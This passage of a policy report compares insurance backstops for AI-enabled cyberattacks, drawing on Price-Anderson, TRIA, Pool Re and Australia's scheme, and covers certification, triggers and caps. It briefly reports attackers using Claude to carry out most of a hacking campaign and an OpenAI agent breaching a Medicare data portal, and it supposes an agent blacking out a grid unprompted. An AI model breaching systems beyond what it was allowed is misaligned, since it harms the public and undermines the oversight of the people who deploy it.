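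In Australia, holders of eligible commercial policies get terrorism cover whether or not they asked for it. When the government declares a terrorist incident, the Terrorism Insurance Act 2003 cancels the terrorism exclusions in their policies. Insurers then have to pay the claims, but they can decide beforehand whether to buy reinsurance from the public pool, the ARPC.

An American version of this rule could cancel AI and cyberwar exclusions after a qualifying attack. This would be the simplest way to protect businesses whose insurers had adopted the new AI exclusions. But it would make insurers cover a risk they had chosen to exclude, so Congress would have to make sure they could buy reinsurance for it.

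Voluntary cover for AI developers might fail in the opposite way. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A company that underestimates its risk would think a fair premium was too high and stay out of a voluntary scheme. The scheme would then cover only the more cautious developers and collect no money from the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. This is one reason Trout wants insurance to be compulsory for developers, as it is for owners of nuclear reactors.

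### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the general view was that companies would not build commercial reactors without a limit on their liability for an accident. The act has been in force ever since, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

Under the act, reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A victim may still sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve, but the owner's coverage pays because it protects anyone who is liable. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not need to prove that anyone was careless.

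This applies even when someone damages a plant on purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists theft and sabotage among the causes of incidents that the act covers. That coverage is the closest nuclear precedent for making a developer pay when a criminal misuses its model.

Each reactor site must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), writes all of it, and in 2025 charged an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. ANI applies the $500 million limit to the whole life of the site, so payments for one accident reduce the cover left for another.

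If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion to the first $500 million, and a surcharge of up to 5% may bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners pay these assessments only after an accident, so they do not have to build up a $15 billion fund in advance. But victims may have to wait, because the act limits the assessments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. The full amount would take more than six years to collect.

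The $16.3 billion also caps the industry's liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has to decide whether to provide more money, and the act does not specify where it would come from. An accident that cost $20 billion, as the grid attack did, would leave $3.7 billion unpaid until Congress acted.

Large reactors have no federal reinsurance that pays automatically, so this last layer is less certain than writers on AI insurance tend to suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report organized by the AI insurance company AIUC, describes a third layer that the government covers. CSIS also puts the federal government behind the private and industry layers. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government does promise to cover damage above the required private insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers contractors that run the Department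 of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per incident.

No accident has yet cost more than the private layer could pay. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Even so, the litigation did not end until 2003. Reactor owners have never had to pay an assessment, so the part of the act that most interests designers of AI insurance has never been tested in a disaster.

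The cap is controversial because it spares owners some of the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. U.S. law would cap liability for a similar accident at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money that they might get much later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits.

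### Proposals to copy it for AI

Trout's nuclear paper proposes making developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they could not sue anyone else. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or threat, or the target, such as critical infrastructure, so the grid attack could qualify.

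Trout and colleagues point out that if victims can sue only the developer, the developer can generally still try to recover some of the money from others who contributed to the blackout. The rule is therefore less generous than it may look to, say, a software company that ignored warnings about the flaw. It mainly saves victims from having to sue a dozen companies, and spares those companies from all having to insure against the same claim.

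Trout would cap liability and make insurance compulsory. For losses that private insurers cannot cover at all, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government program that charges developers fees based on their risk. Trout prefers this to a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, under which courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked an uninsurable one. The government program should lead to fewer lawsuits if the government can price the risk accurately. That would be difficult, since insurers are withdrawing partly because they cannot do so.

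In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for developers of frontier models, an industry-run risk pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. This resembles Price-Anderson, except that Stetler's pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, while reactor owners pool their money for a rare disaster. If an attack caused $20 billion in losses, those above the developer's private coverage would therefore fall almost entirely on the federal government.

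Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear utilities have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which supplies the $1.06 billion of first-party cover that every reactor site must have for cleaning up after an accident. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise and a first layer of cover, but not most of the money. Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the rest, although they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. The government would pay for losses that exceed all of this cover.

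CSIS proposes introducing the federal layer in stages. State regulators would first map which AI losses businesses cannot insure, and a national incident database would provide data for sizing the backstop. Federal money would then cover losses beyond what the industry's money could cover. CSIS calls this a Price-Anderson-style backstop in its summary and a TRIA-style one elsewhere. These are different designs, since TRIA reinsures victims' policies and has no industry fund that pays first.

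The AIUC report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the private and industry layers of the nuclear scheme, and it estimates that the largest catastrophe private markets could bear is in the low tens of billions. CSIS cites the report for an AI scheme with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The report's text does not propose those amounts for AI, and the proportions in its diagram of an AI version are marked as illustrative. No one has yet published a worked-out size for the industry layer of an AI scheme.

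| | Private cover | Industry's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Compulsory, $500 million per site | $15 billion in assessments after an accident | Congress decides above the cap |
| Trout (2024) | Compulsory for developers, up to a cap | Insurers pool their capacity, or developers form a mutual | A separate program for uninsurable losses |
| Stetler | Compulsory for frontier developers | Pool for recurring, smaller losses | Reinsures extreme losses |
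| CSIS | A first layer of loss stays with private companies | Pays before the government | Added in stages |
| Trout and colleagues | First layer from traditional insurers | Mutual that developers own | Pays losses above the private layers |

Not all of these proposals clearly cover deliberate misuse. CSIS wants the law to define "a defined category of foundation model failure" that qualifies for payment. In the grid attack, the model may not have failed in any technical sense, because it found a software flaw as its users asked. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which also borrows from Price-Anderson, takes its examples from health care and self-driving vehicles, where the usual worry is an accident. Trout and colleagues list the collapse of critical infrastructure among the risks that need a government backstop, but they warn that insurers will always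 struggle to control or price criminal misuse. A scheme for AI-enabled attacks would have to include misuse explicitly.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

Price-Anderson can raise $15 billion without ruining any company because it spreads the cost over 95 reactors. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business use. If five developers had to split equally the part of a $20 billion loss above the first $500 million, each would owe $3.9 billion. That is about 25 times the basic assessment on one reactor, though some companies own many reactors and would owe an assessment on each. The largest developers might manage this over several years, but a smaller one could go bankrupt because of an attack that used a competitor's model. Congress could protect small developers by basing assessments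 on revenue, but then two or three companies would pay most of the bill.

It is also much harder to establish which company should pay than after a nuclear accident, when the source of the radiation is known. CSIS notes that Price-Anderson covers a small number of plants in known locations under a single regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Misuse makes this harder still, because attackers may use one model to find the flaw and another to write the attack, and neither necessarily leaves a trace in the finished code.

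A developer that runs its model on its own servers can at least search its records, and can sometimes connect an attack to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed attackers had used Claude against dozens of targets, with the model carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic found that evidence itself, but a developer that would owe billions as a result might search less thoroughly. A liability scheme would therefore need independent investigators with access to these records.

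If the attackers used an open-weight model, the records are on their own computers. Trout's nuclear paper does not discuss this case, and the nuclear precedent is not much help. A reactor owner who has to pay for sabotage can put up fences and hire guards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control the copies that other people have downloaded. Its last chance to reduce the risk is before release.

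Congress could make any company that publishes a dangerous model liable for later attacks. That might work for an American company with money, but the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Congress could also create a fund for attacks in which no solvent developer can be found, similar to the UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An AI levy would fall on the developers that the law can reach, most of which keep their weights private, so they would pay for attacks that used their foreign competitors' models.

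Copying the nuclear system's insurance exclusions could make this problem worse. Because Price-Anderson pays for nuclear accidents, all other property and liability policies in the United States exclude them. If AI law worked the same way, a factory that lost power in the grid attack could no longer claim on its own insurance. It would have to rely on the developer's cover, which might not exist if the attackers had used a downloaded model.

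Developers might also be unable to pay. CSIS reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of insurance and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Developers' contracts typically cap what they owe a customer at 12 months of fees. These contracts would not stop most victims of the grid attack from suing, because a household that lost power never signed one. How much the household could collect would depend on the developer's insurance and assets.

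Trout proposes setting the liability cap well above what developers could pay themselves and requiring them to insure up to it. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. But $200 billion is 4,000 times the limit of the largest specialist AI policies. Requiring developers to buy insurance does not help if no one sells it, so compulsory cover would have to start small or wait until an industry pool and a federal layer are in place.

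For AI-enabled attacks, the case for reinsuring victims' policies is stronger, because the money reaches operators and businesses whichever model the attackers used. The main weakness of this approach is that it does nothing for people without insurance. The backstop could repay the victims' insurers first, so that victims would not have to wait for an investigation, and then charge the developer part of the cost if investigators found that attackers had misused a model on its servers. If the attackers had used an open-weight model from a company beyond the reach of US law, however, insurers, their customers and taxpayers would bear the cost.

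## Certification: deciding which attacks count

A government that reinsures victims' policies needs a way to decide which attacks it will help insurers pay for. Under TRIA, the Secretary of the Treasury makes that decision by certifying an event as an act of terrorism. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision, and insurers cannot challenge it in court.

### How the US Treasury certifies an attack

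The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a report on the bill to renew the program, reprints the legal definition of an act of terrorism. To certify an event under it, the Secretary has to go through these steps:

1. **Consultation.** The Secretary consults the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General, but does not need their agreement.
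2. **Danger.** The act must be violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
3. **Location.** It must have caused damage in the United States. Damage abroad counts only at a US mission, such as an embassy, or to certain aircraft and ships.
4. **Intent.** One or more individuals must have committed the act as part of an effort to coerce the US population, or to influence the US government's policy or conduct by coercion.
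5. **War.** The act must not be part of a war that Congress has declared, although workers' compensation claims can still qualify if it is.
6. **Minimum loss.** Property and casualty insurance losses must exceed $5 million in total.

The war exception is very narrow. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the exception would not have applied during the wars in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq. The intent test was stricter until 2007, because the attacker also had to be acting for a foreign person or interest. That requirement would have ruled out an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

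Certification makes insurers eligible for federal money, but they receive none until total losses pass a trigger much higher than the certification threshold. A contractor must open a website where insurers can submit claims within seven days of certification, according to GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020). No insurer has submitted a claim this way, because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an event.

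### Boston and the cost of silence

In April 2013 two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Insurers and their trade associations told GAO that they clearly saw this as terrorism and were confused when the Treasury did not certify it. The Treasury never told them whether it was reviewing the bombing or why it did not certify it. The likely reason is that the property and casualty claims reported to Massachusetts regulators came to far less than the $5 million threshold for certification.

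The silence mattered because a policy's payout can depend on certification. Suppose one restaurant near the finish line bought terrorism cover and another refused it. The first restaurant's insurer has to pay whether or not the Treasury certifies the bombing. The second restaurant's policy excludes "certified acts of terrorism", a common wording, so its insurer has to pay only if the Treasury does not certify it.

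Until the Treasury announces a decision, the second restaurant's insurer risks either paying a claim it does not owe or refusing one it does, which would break both the contract and state law on handling claims. Most of the insurers GAO interviewed worried about this, but GAO interviewed only five.

GAO also found that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security had different understandings of the department's role in the consultation, and that the Treasury had no written agreement with either department it had to consult. GAO recommended that the Treasury put those agreements in writing and announce when it was considering an event for review. The Treasury agreed, and its regulations now require it to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review.

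### The 2026 reauthorization bills

The House of Representatives tried to add deadlines when it voted to extend TRIA to the end of 2034. The committee's version gave the Secretary 90 days from the public notice to certify an event, with no extension. APPA, the association of publicly owned electric utilities, reports that the text changed at the Treasury's request to allow more flexibility, and that the House passed the bill 373 to 15 on 29 June.

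In the version that passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Secretary could extend a review if there was too little information to decide, but not beyond one year after the damage occurred. If the deadline passed without a decision, the Secretary could no longer certify the event. Certification would be irrevocable. The Treasury would have to explain in a regular report to Congress why it had not certified an event it had reviewed.

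The bill would also raise the minimum loss to $10 million for events from 2029. Mike Flood, the bill's sponsor, told the House that this would keep it in line with inflation, which is roughly right for a limit set in 2002. Flood's original bill proposed $25 million, but the committee settled on $10 million. The committee also voted down a separate amendment that, among other things, would have ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee.

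These deadlines would help only after the Treasury had opened a review. The bill would not require the Treasury to open one, or to announce that an event was not under review, so insurers could face the same silence as after Boston. The explanations to Congress would not help either, because they would cover only events for which the Treasury had published a notice.

The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The text that senators introduced in April, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would extend the program to 2034 and adjust some recoupment dates. It would not change certification, so the Treasury would have no new deadlines and the minimum loss would stay at $5 million. On 7 December, Newsroom America reported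 that the House would vote the next day on a terrorism insurance bill, which it listed under the Senate bill's title.

Neither the House bill nor the Senate's April text would change the tests of danger, location and intent, which cause most of the difficulty with cyberattacks.

### Certification in Britain and Australia

Britain's Treasury also has to certify an attack before Pool Re can pay, but if it refuses, a tribunal can decide instead. TRIA gives insurers no such remedy. The British Treasury has used its power to certify, for example after the Irish Republican Army bombed central Manchester in 1996. Pool Re paid those claims from its own funds.

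British law defines terrorism as the acts of people connected with an organization that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence. "Organization" includes any association of people, but an attacker with no links to anyone else might not fit the definition. Even if an attack is certified, victims may not be paid. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, police closed Borough Market for more than a week, and many traders could not claim for lost income because their premises were undamaged. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover such losses.

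In Australia, the responsible minister declares a terrorist incident after consulting the Attorney-General. The Treasurer made the first declaration a month after the Sydney siege of December 2014, in which a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café and two of them died. The declaration canceled the terrorism exclusions in eligible policies, so nearby businesses could claim. The losses were small enough for insurers to pay without help from the ARPC.

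The gunman's motives were unclear. He had demanded an Islamic State flag, but he also had a long history of personal grievances and criminal charges. In May 2017 the coroner found that the siege fell within the accepted definition of terrorism, but left open whether the gunman had acted for Islamic State or had used its reputation to frighten people. If the minister had waited for those findings, businesses would not have known for more than two years whether they had cover.

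| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Treasury Secretary | Treasury, or a tribunal if the Treasury refuses | Responsible minister |
| Required purpose | To coerce the US population or government | To overthrow or influence a government by force or violence | To advance a political, religious or ideological cause by coercing a government or intimidating the public |
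| Minimum loss for certification | $5 million | None | None |
| Cyberattacks | Can qualify if the policy is of an eligible type | Pool Re covers physical damage and the income lost as a result | Definition includes serious disruption of electronic systems, but regulations exclude computer crime |

In Australia, a minister could declare a cyberattack on the power grid a terrorist incident, and the public reinsurer might still owe nothing for it. Certification achieves little unless the list of covered losses matches the definition of an attack.

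### The same blackout with different attackers

The Treasury clarified in 2021 that TRIA can cover terrorism losses on eligible cyber policies. But in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, GAO's statement to Congress on renewing the program, Naamane (2025) gives three reasons a cyberattack might not qualify. Stealing data or overloading a website may not be violent or dangerous. A ransomware gang may want only money. And the damage may occur abroad, for example if an American company keeps its data on a foreign server.

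The location test is hard to apply to attacks on shared technology. If an attacker disables a cloud provider's servers in Ireland and hospitals in Ohio have to cancel operations, the patients and the lost income are in Ohio, but the "damage" may not be. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports a proposal from the Centers for Better Insurance to extend the certification criteria to acts that cause losses involving electronic data. This would resolve some of the uncertainty about damage, but it would not address the attackers' motives.

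The power grid attack described earlier, which caused $6 billion of insured losses, does not raise the problems of danger or location because the attackers burned out transformers in the United States. Whether the Treasury could certify it depends on who the attackers were and what they wanted.

**An extortion gang** demands $50 million from the electricity company. The blackout affects the public as a terrorist attack would, but the gang is trying to coerce a company, so the Secretary would probably have to refuse certification. DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021, said afterward that it was apolitical and only wanted money. A statement like that would make certification even harder.

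The gang's victims would still be insured, since cyber policies commonly cover extortion, but their insurers would owe the full $6 billion without federal help. The Secretary could read the law more broadly and argue that a gang that keeps the power off until it gets paid is coercing the population. No court could overturn that reading, but an insurer can hardly set its premiums on the assumption that a future Secretary will adopt it.

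An attacker might make no demand, leave no message and never be identified. TRIA does not require the Secretary to name the attacker, but it does require a finding about the attacker's purpose. The Secretary might infer the purpose from the choice of target and the absence of a ransom demand. TRIA does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

Finding out who was responsible can take months. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia for the February 2022 attack on Viasat after about 11 weeks, and for NotPetya after almost eight months. If the Treasury had published a notice a month after NotPetya, the House committee's original deadline would have passed before they blamed Russia. The one-year extension in the final House bill would have left enough time.

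AI may make attackers harder to identify. Investigators often link attacks by reused code and familiar habits, and an attacker who has a model write new code for each target leaves fewer of these clues. Investigators can use AI too, so this advantage may not last.

An AI agent might also cause the blackout without any human intending an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach until September.

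If an agent did the same to a power grid, none of the three countries' definitions would fit. TRIA requires an individual who was trying to coerce someone, Britain requires people connected with an organization, and Australia requires a political, religious or ideological cause. A harder case could arise if someone told an agent to steal from one company and the agent disabled a power station in the process, because that person would be a criminal but would not have intended a blackout.

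An incident that no one intended is arguably not misuse, and a legislature could leave it to the developer's liability insurance. That would be more practical here than after a criminal attack, because a developer running its own agent can identify itself as the source. But the victims' insurers would face the same claims for burned-out transformers and spoiled food. The Medicare case also shows a problem with starting a deadline on the date of the damage. If the developer says nothing for three months, the government loses a quarter of the year the House bill would allow.

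**A state-backed group** is the most likely of the four to meet TRIA's intent test. A foreign government might black out a region to make the United States drop its support for an ally, which would be coercion. If it instead wanted to delay troop movements, its purpose would be military and the Secretary would have a harder decision. The exception for declared war would apply only if Congress had declared war.

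American intelligence agencies also worry about this attacker. In early 2024 they and their allies warned that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had broken into American infrastructure to prepare for destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, by Business Executives for National Security, cites this warning in its case for a backstop. The Treasury might well be able to certify such an attack, but insurers might owe very little for it because their policies have their own war exclusions.

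### When insurers treat a cyberattack as war

Nearly all insurance policies exclude war because insurers cannot estimate how often wars will happen, and a large one could bankrupt them all. The traditional wording was written with armies in mind, and the NotPetya cyberattack raised the question of whether it also applied to malware.

The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion when the NotPetya malware spread through tens of thousands of its computers. Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software. Its insurers, including ACE American, refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. They argued that Russia had created NotPetya to harm Ukraine.

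A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. According to BENS, the appeals court held that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action". The judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible, because either way they did not think the exclusion's ordinary meaning extended to malware that reached a drug company through accounting software. The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

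Merck's victory depended on old wording, which insurers could change. Lloyd's had already told its members to do so in August 2022. Since 31 March 2023, new and renewed standalone cyber policies at Lloyd's have had to exclude both war and any state-backed cyberattack that significantly impairs a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must also make clear whether it covers computers outside the affected state and how the insurer and the customer will decide which state was behind an attack.

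Under model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, the main evidence that a state was behind a cyberattack is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has publicly blamed one. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference, but it has to prove that a state was responsible. If Washington blames a foreign state for a blackout, some American businesses may therefore lose their insurance, an effect that its diplomats may not have intended.

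The new wording still leaves much to dispute. A ten-day blackout in one region would be a disaster for the people who live there, but it may not significantly impair the functioning of the United States as a whole. The exclusion is most likely to apply to larger attacks, when a backstop would be most useful. BENS reports that insurers have increasingly limited their cyber policies since the Merck ruling.

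TRIA does not fill this gap. Under it, the government pays part of what insurers owe, so it pays nothing if a valid exclusion means they owe nothing. Insurers' duty to offer terrorism cover probably does not help either, because that cover only has to match the terms of the rest of the policy.

| Cause of the blackout | Could the Treasury certify it? | Would victims' policies pay? |
|---|---|---|
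| Extortion gang | Probably not | Usually yes |
| Unidentified attacker | Only if the Secretary infers an intent to coerce | Probably, since insurers would struggle to prove that a state was involved |
| AI agent that no one told to attack | No | Depends on the policy's wording, including any AI exclusion |
| State-backed group | Yes, if it was trying to coerce the public or the government | Often disputed, and no under some newer cyber policies |

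TRIA is therefore a poor match for private cyber insurance. Insurers are most likely to owe the full $6 billion when criminals attack their customers, but they would probably get no federal help with those losses. Insurers are also working hardest to exclude the kind of attack that best fits TRIA's definition.

### Should a backstop cover what insurers exclude?

BENS wants a new federal backstop for cyberattacks that insurance policies now exclude as war. Insurers would form a reinsurance pool modeled on Pool Re, with a Treasury guarantee. The pool would also cover the income businesses lose when an attack interrupts their work.

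FDD (2025) argues that federal reinsurance would lower insurers' cost of capital, so they could cover more companies. Under its proposal, the government would reinsure only the risks that cyber policies already cover, and payments would start once total insured losses pass a set level. The government would not have to decide whether an attacker was a criminal, a terrorist or a spy.

Suppose that a state-backed group causes the blackout and that half of the $6 billion is on policies that exclude such attacks. FDD's program could share the $3 billion that insurers owe on the other policies, but the businesses with exclusions would get nothing. BENS's pool would instead pay for the $3 billion that the policies exclude. If an extortion gang caused the blackout, FDD's program could help with all $6 billion, while BENS's pool would pay nothing if it covered only war exclusions.

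FDD's approach lets insurers determine the scope of the backstop, since every new exclusion reduces what the government might have to pay. That protects taxpayers, but the program could shrink as the threat grows. BENS's approach could instead expand the program, because insurers have a reason to widen their war exclusions if the public pool pays for whatever they exclude. Congress could prevent this by writing the exclusion into law.

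BENS would have the Treasury declare a covered event, as it does under TRIA, without revealing who was behind the attack. The Treasury would only have to establish that the attack was large enough. This would protect intelligence sources and let the government help a hospital with its bills without accusing another country. Someone would still have to decide whether a war exclusion applied, because that would determine whether the insurer or the pool bore the loss. But the victim might be paid promptly while the two argued about the attacker, which would still be an improvement on Merck's six-year wait.

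Combining the two proposals would suit AI-enabled attacks better. The backstop could share the losses that policies already cover, as FDD proposes, and a qualifying attack could cancel exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks, as under the Australian rule. Insurers would then have one set of claims and no reason to argue about the attacker's nationality. Congress would still need an exception for open warfare, because a conflict that destroyed ports and cities would far exceed what an insurance program could handle.

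### Replacing the minister's judgment

Ministers can consider secret evidence and respond to attacks that no one foresaw. But they may hesitate to certify an attack if doing so would commit billions of dollars or anger a foreign government. They may also certify one because the victims are politically important. Insurers cannot easily price either possibility.

Alternatively, an independent body could judge how severe an attack was. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that the insurance industry funds, began doing this publicly in February 2025. Its committee of experts rates major cyber events from one to five according to their financial cost and how many British organizations they affected, regardless of the attacker's motive.

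The center put the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in category 2, with an estimated cost of £270–440 million. It put the attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later that year in category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations. It published both ratings within about two months of the attacks, much less time than the official attribution of NotPetya took.

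These ratings would be an imperfect test for a backstop. They measure the cost to the economy, whereas a backstop shares insured losses. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance for the attack, so a backstop might have had little to pay despite the high rating. The British government instead guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, without any certification process. The estimates also have wide ranges. If public money depended on whether an attack had cost £300 million, an estimate of £270–440 million would not show whether it had. And if insurers stood to gain from a high rating, they should probably not fund the body that gives it.

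Another option is to define a qualifying attack in advance. Naamane recommends that any federal cyber program set criteria for the type and size of attack it covers. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann reads GAO's findings as supporting a program separate from TRIA. In 2022 GAO asked the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and CISA to assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on infrastructure called for a federal insurance response, but as of April 2025 the Treasury had no date for finishing the assessment.

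A fixed definition might cover any unauthorized access to computers that stops a listed type of infrastructure in the United States for more than 24 hours, except during open warfare. A blackout caused by such an intrusion would qualify whether the attacker was a gang, a foreign government or unidentified. It would also qualify if an AI agent broke in without being instructed to, but an outage caused by a faulty update like CrowdStrike's would not.

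Such a definition would still produce disputes. The Colonial Pipeline Company shut down its own pipeline, so its insurers might have argued that the ransomware had not stopped it. A 24-hour limit could also tempt an operator to slow its restart as the limit approached. Someone would have to settle these disputes, but they concern facts that engineers can check, such as when the pumps stopped and whether it was safe to restart them, rather than what the attacker was thinking.

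The definition of a covered attack should probably not mention AI. If the backstop covered only AI-enabled attacks, insurers would have to prove that the attackers had used a model, and the evidence might be on a computer in another country. Two hospitals could suffer identical losses, and only the one whose attacker had left records with a developer would qualify. A program for serious cyberattacks in general would cover both hospitals. Investigators could still try to identify the model afterwards, when the government decides whether to charge its developer part of the cost.

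Whoever applies the definition needs a deadline that runs from the attack or its discovery, so that an agency cannot delay the decision by never opening a review. Insurers also need a way to appeal if the agency refuses to certify an attack, as they have in Britain. The Treasury could keep the narrower job of deciding whether an attack was part of open warfare, but it would need evidence from the intelligence agencies.

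## Loss triggers, event definitions and caps

When an attack qualifies for a backstop, the government starts paying only after total insured losses pass the loss trigger, and it stops at the cap. TRIA sets the trigger at $200 million and the cap at $100 billion, both counted over a calendar year.

### TRIA's $200 million trigger

The trigger applies to the insurance industry's combined losses from certified attacks. If one attack in March costs insurers $120 million and another in September costs them $90 million, together they pass the trigger, although neither would alone.

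Under the U.S. Treasury's amended text of *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, a loss counts if it results from a certified attack and an eligible commercial policy covers it. The total therefore includes the part that insurers will bear themselves, but excludes uninsured losses, household policies and several commercial lines, such as professional liability and commercial auto insurance. In the $20 billion blackout described earlier, at most the $6 billion that commercial insurers owed could count.

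After losses pass the trigger, an insurer receives money only if its own losses exceed its deductible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, each insurer's deductible is 20% of its premiums in the eligible lines, and the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount.

But because the government pays nothing until the industry's losses reach the trigger, the last few claims needed to reach it are very valuable to insurers. Suppose a small insurer collects $50 million a year in eligible premiums, so that its deductible is $10 million, and an attack leaves it owing $60 million. The government pays the insurer $40 million if the industry's total is $201 million and nothing if it is $199 million, so an extra $2 million of claims anywhere in the industry can bring this insurer $40 million.

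The Treasury determines the total, and no court can review its figure. Under U.S. Treasury (2024) rules, an insurer must report its claims within 60 days of opening the first one and update the report every month. The report lists what the insurer has paid and set aside for each claim. When the total passes $200 million, the Treasury announces a "Program Trigger Event". It then pays only for claims that the insurer has properly investigated and has paid or is ready to pay.

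The trigger was $100 million in 2015 and rose by $20 million a year until 2020. AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modeling company, describes this change as an attempt to move more of the risk to private insurers. Congress seems reluctant to go further. The House committee amendment that called for a study of annual fees would also have raised the trigger to $250 million and cut the federal share to 70%, but Hermann reports that it lost by 49 votes to 2.

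### What a trigger can measure

A backstop could start paying when one certified event causes enough losses, or when the industry's losses over a year pass a set total. TRIA combines the two, since the Treasury certifies each attack separately but adds up the losses from all certified attacks in a year. A parametric trigger instead depends on a measurement, such as the number of hours a region has been without power.

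| Trigger | Data it needs | How fast it pays | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from one certified event | Evidence about the attack, and a way to tell which claims came from it | Months, because officials must certify the event and insurers must report claims | Misses a series of smaller attacks |
| Industry losses over a year | Reports from all insurers, using the same definitions | Months, because cyber claims can grow long after an attack | Can pay for an ordinary bad year |
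| Parametric | Reliable measurements and an agreed threshold | Days or weeks | Can open after a cheap outage and stay shut after an expensive one |

Speed is the main attraction of a parametric trigger. Caribbean governments buy parametric hurricane insurance from a regional facility, CCRIF, which aims to pay within 14 days because it does not have to wait for a damage inspection.

The errors can be large, though. Suppose a backstop opens when an attack leaves at least 500,000 customers without power for 24 hours. Attackers burn out several transformers, but the electricity company reroutes power within 20 hours. Insurers owe $3 billion, and the backstop does not open. Another attack does open it by cutting power for 30 hours over a holiday weekend, but insurers owe only $50 million.

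The second error matters much less if the measurement only activates the backstop and payments still depend on each insurer's claims. Few insurers would have losses above their deductibles, so the government would pay little. This is a reason to set a parametric threshold low and let the deductibles screen out small losses.

Some expensive attacks involve no public outage. Merck's NotPetya losses came from damage to its own computers, which measurements of power or water supply would not have registered. A parametric trigger could speed up help after a blackout, but a backstop for cyberattacks in general also needs a trigger based on losses.

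### FDD's separate cyber program

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies has proposed replacing TRIA's certification with such a trigger. In its 2026 comment to the Treasury, it argues that insured terrorism losses are rare and could be catastrophic, while most cyber losses are routine and insurers can price and pay them without help. It says public money is needed only when many policyholders across the market suffer losses from the same cause.

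The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025) had set out the think tank's design in more detail a year earlier. The two versions agree on most points but differ on the trigger.

| | 2025 memo | 2026 comment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Claims from a single incident reach a share of the whole market's premiums, for example 50% | An industry-wide total of losses |
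| Who decides what counts | A small board of cybersecurity and insurance experts | Not specified |
| Deductible | Set by Treasury regulation, perhaps starting from TRIA's | Set by Treasury regulation |
| Co-payment | A small share, for example 10% | A small share |
| Cap | A multiple of average yearly premiums over the past five years | A cap of unspecified size |
| Recoupment | A surcharge on cyber policies after a payout | The same |

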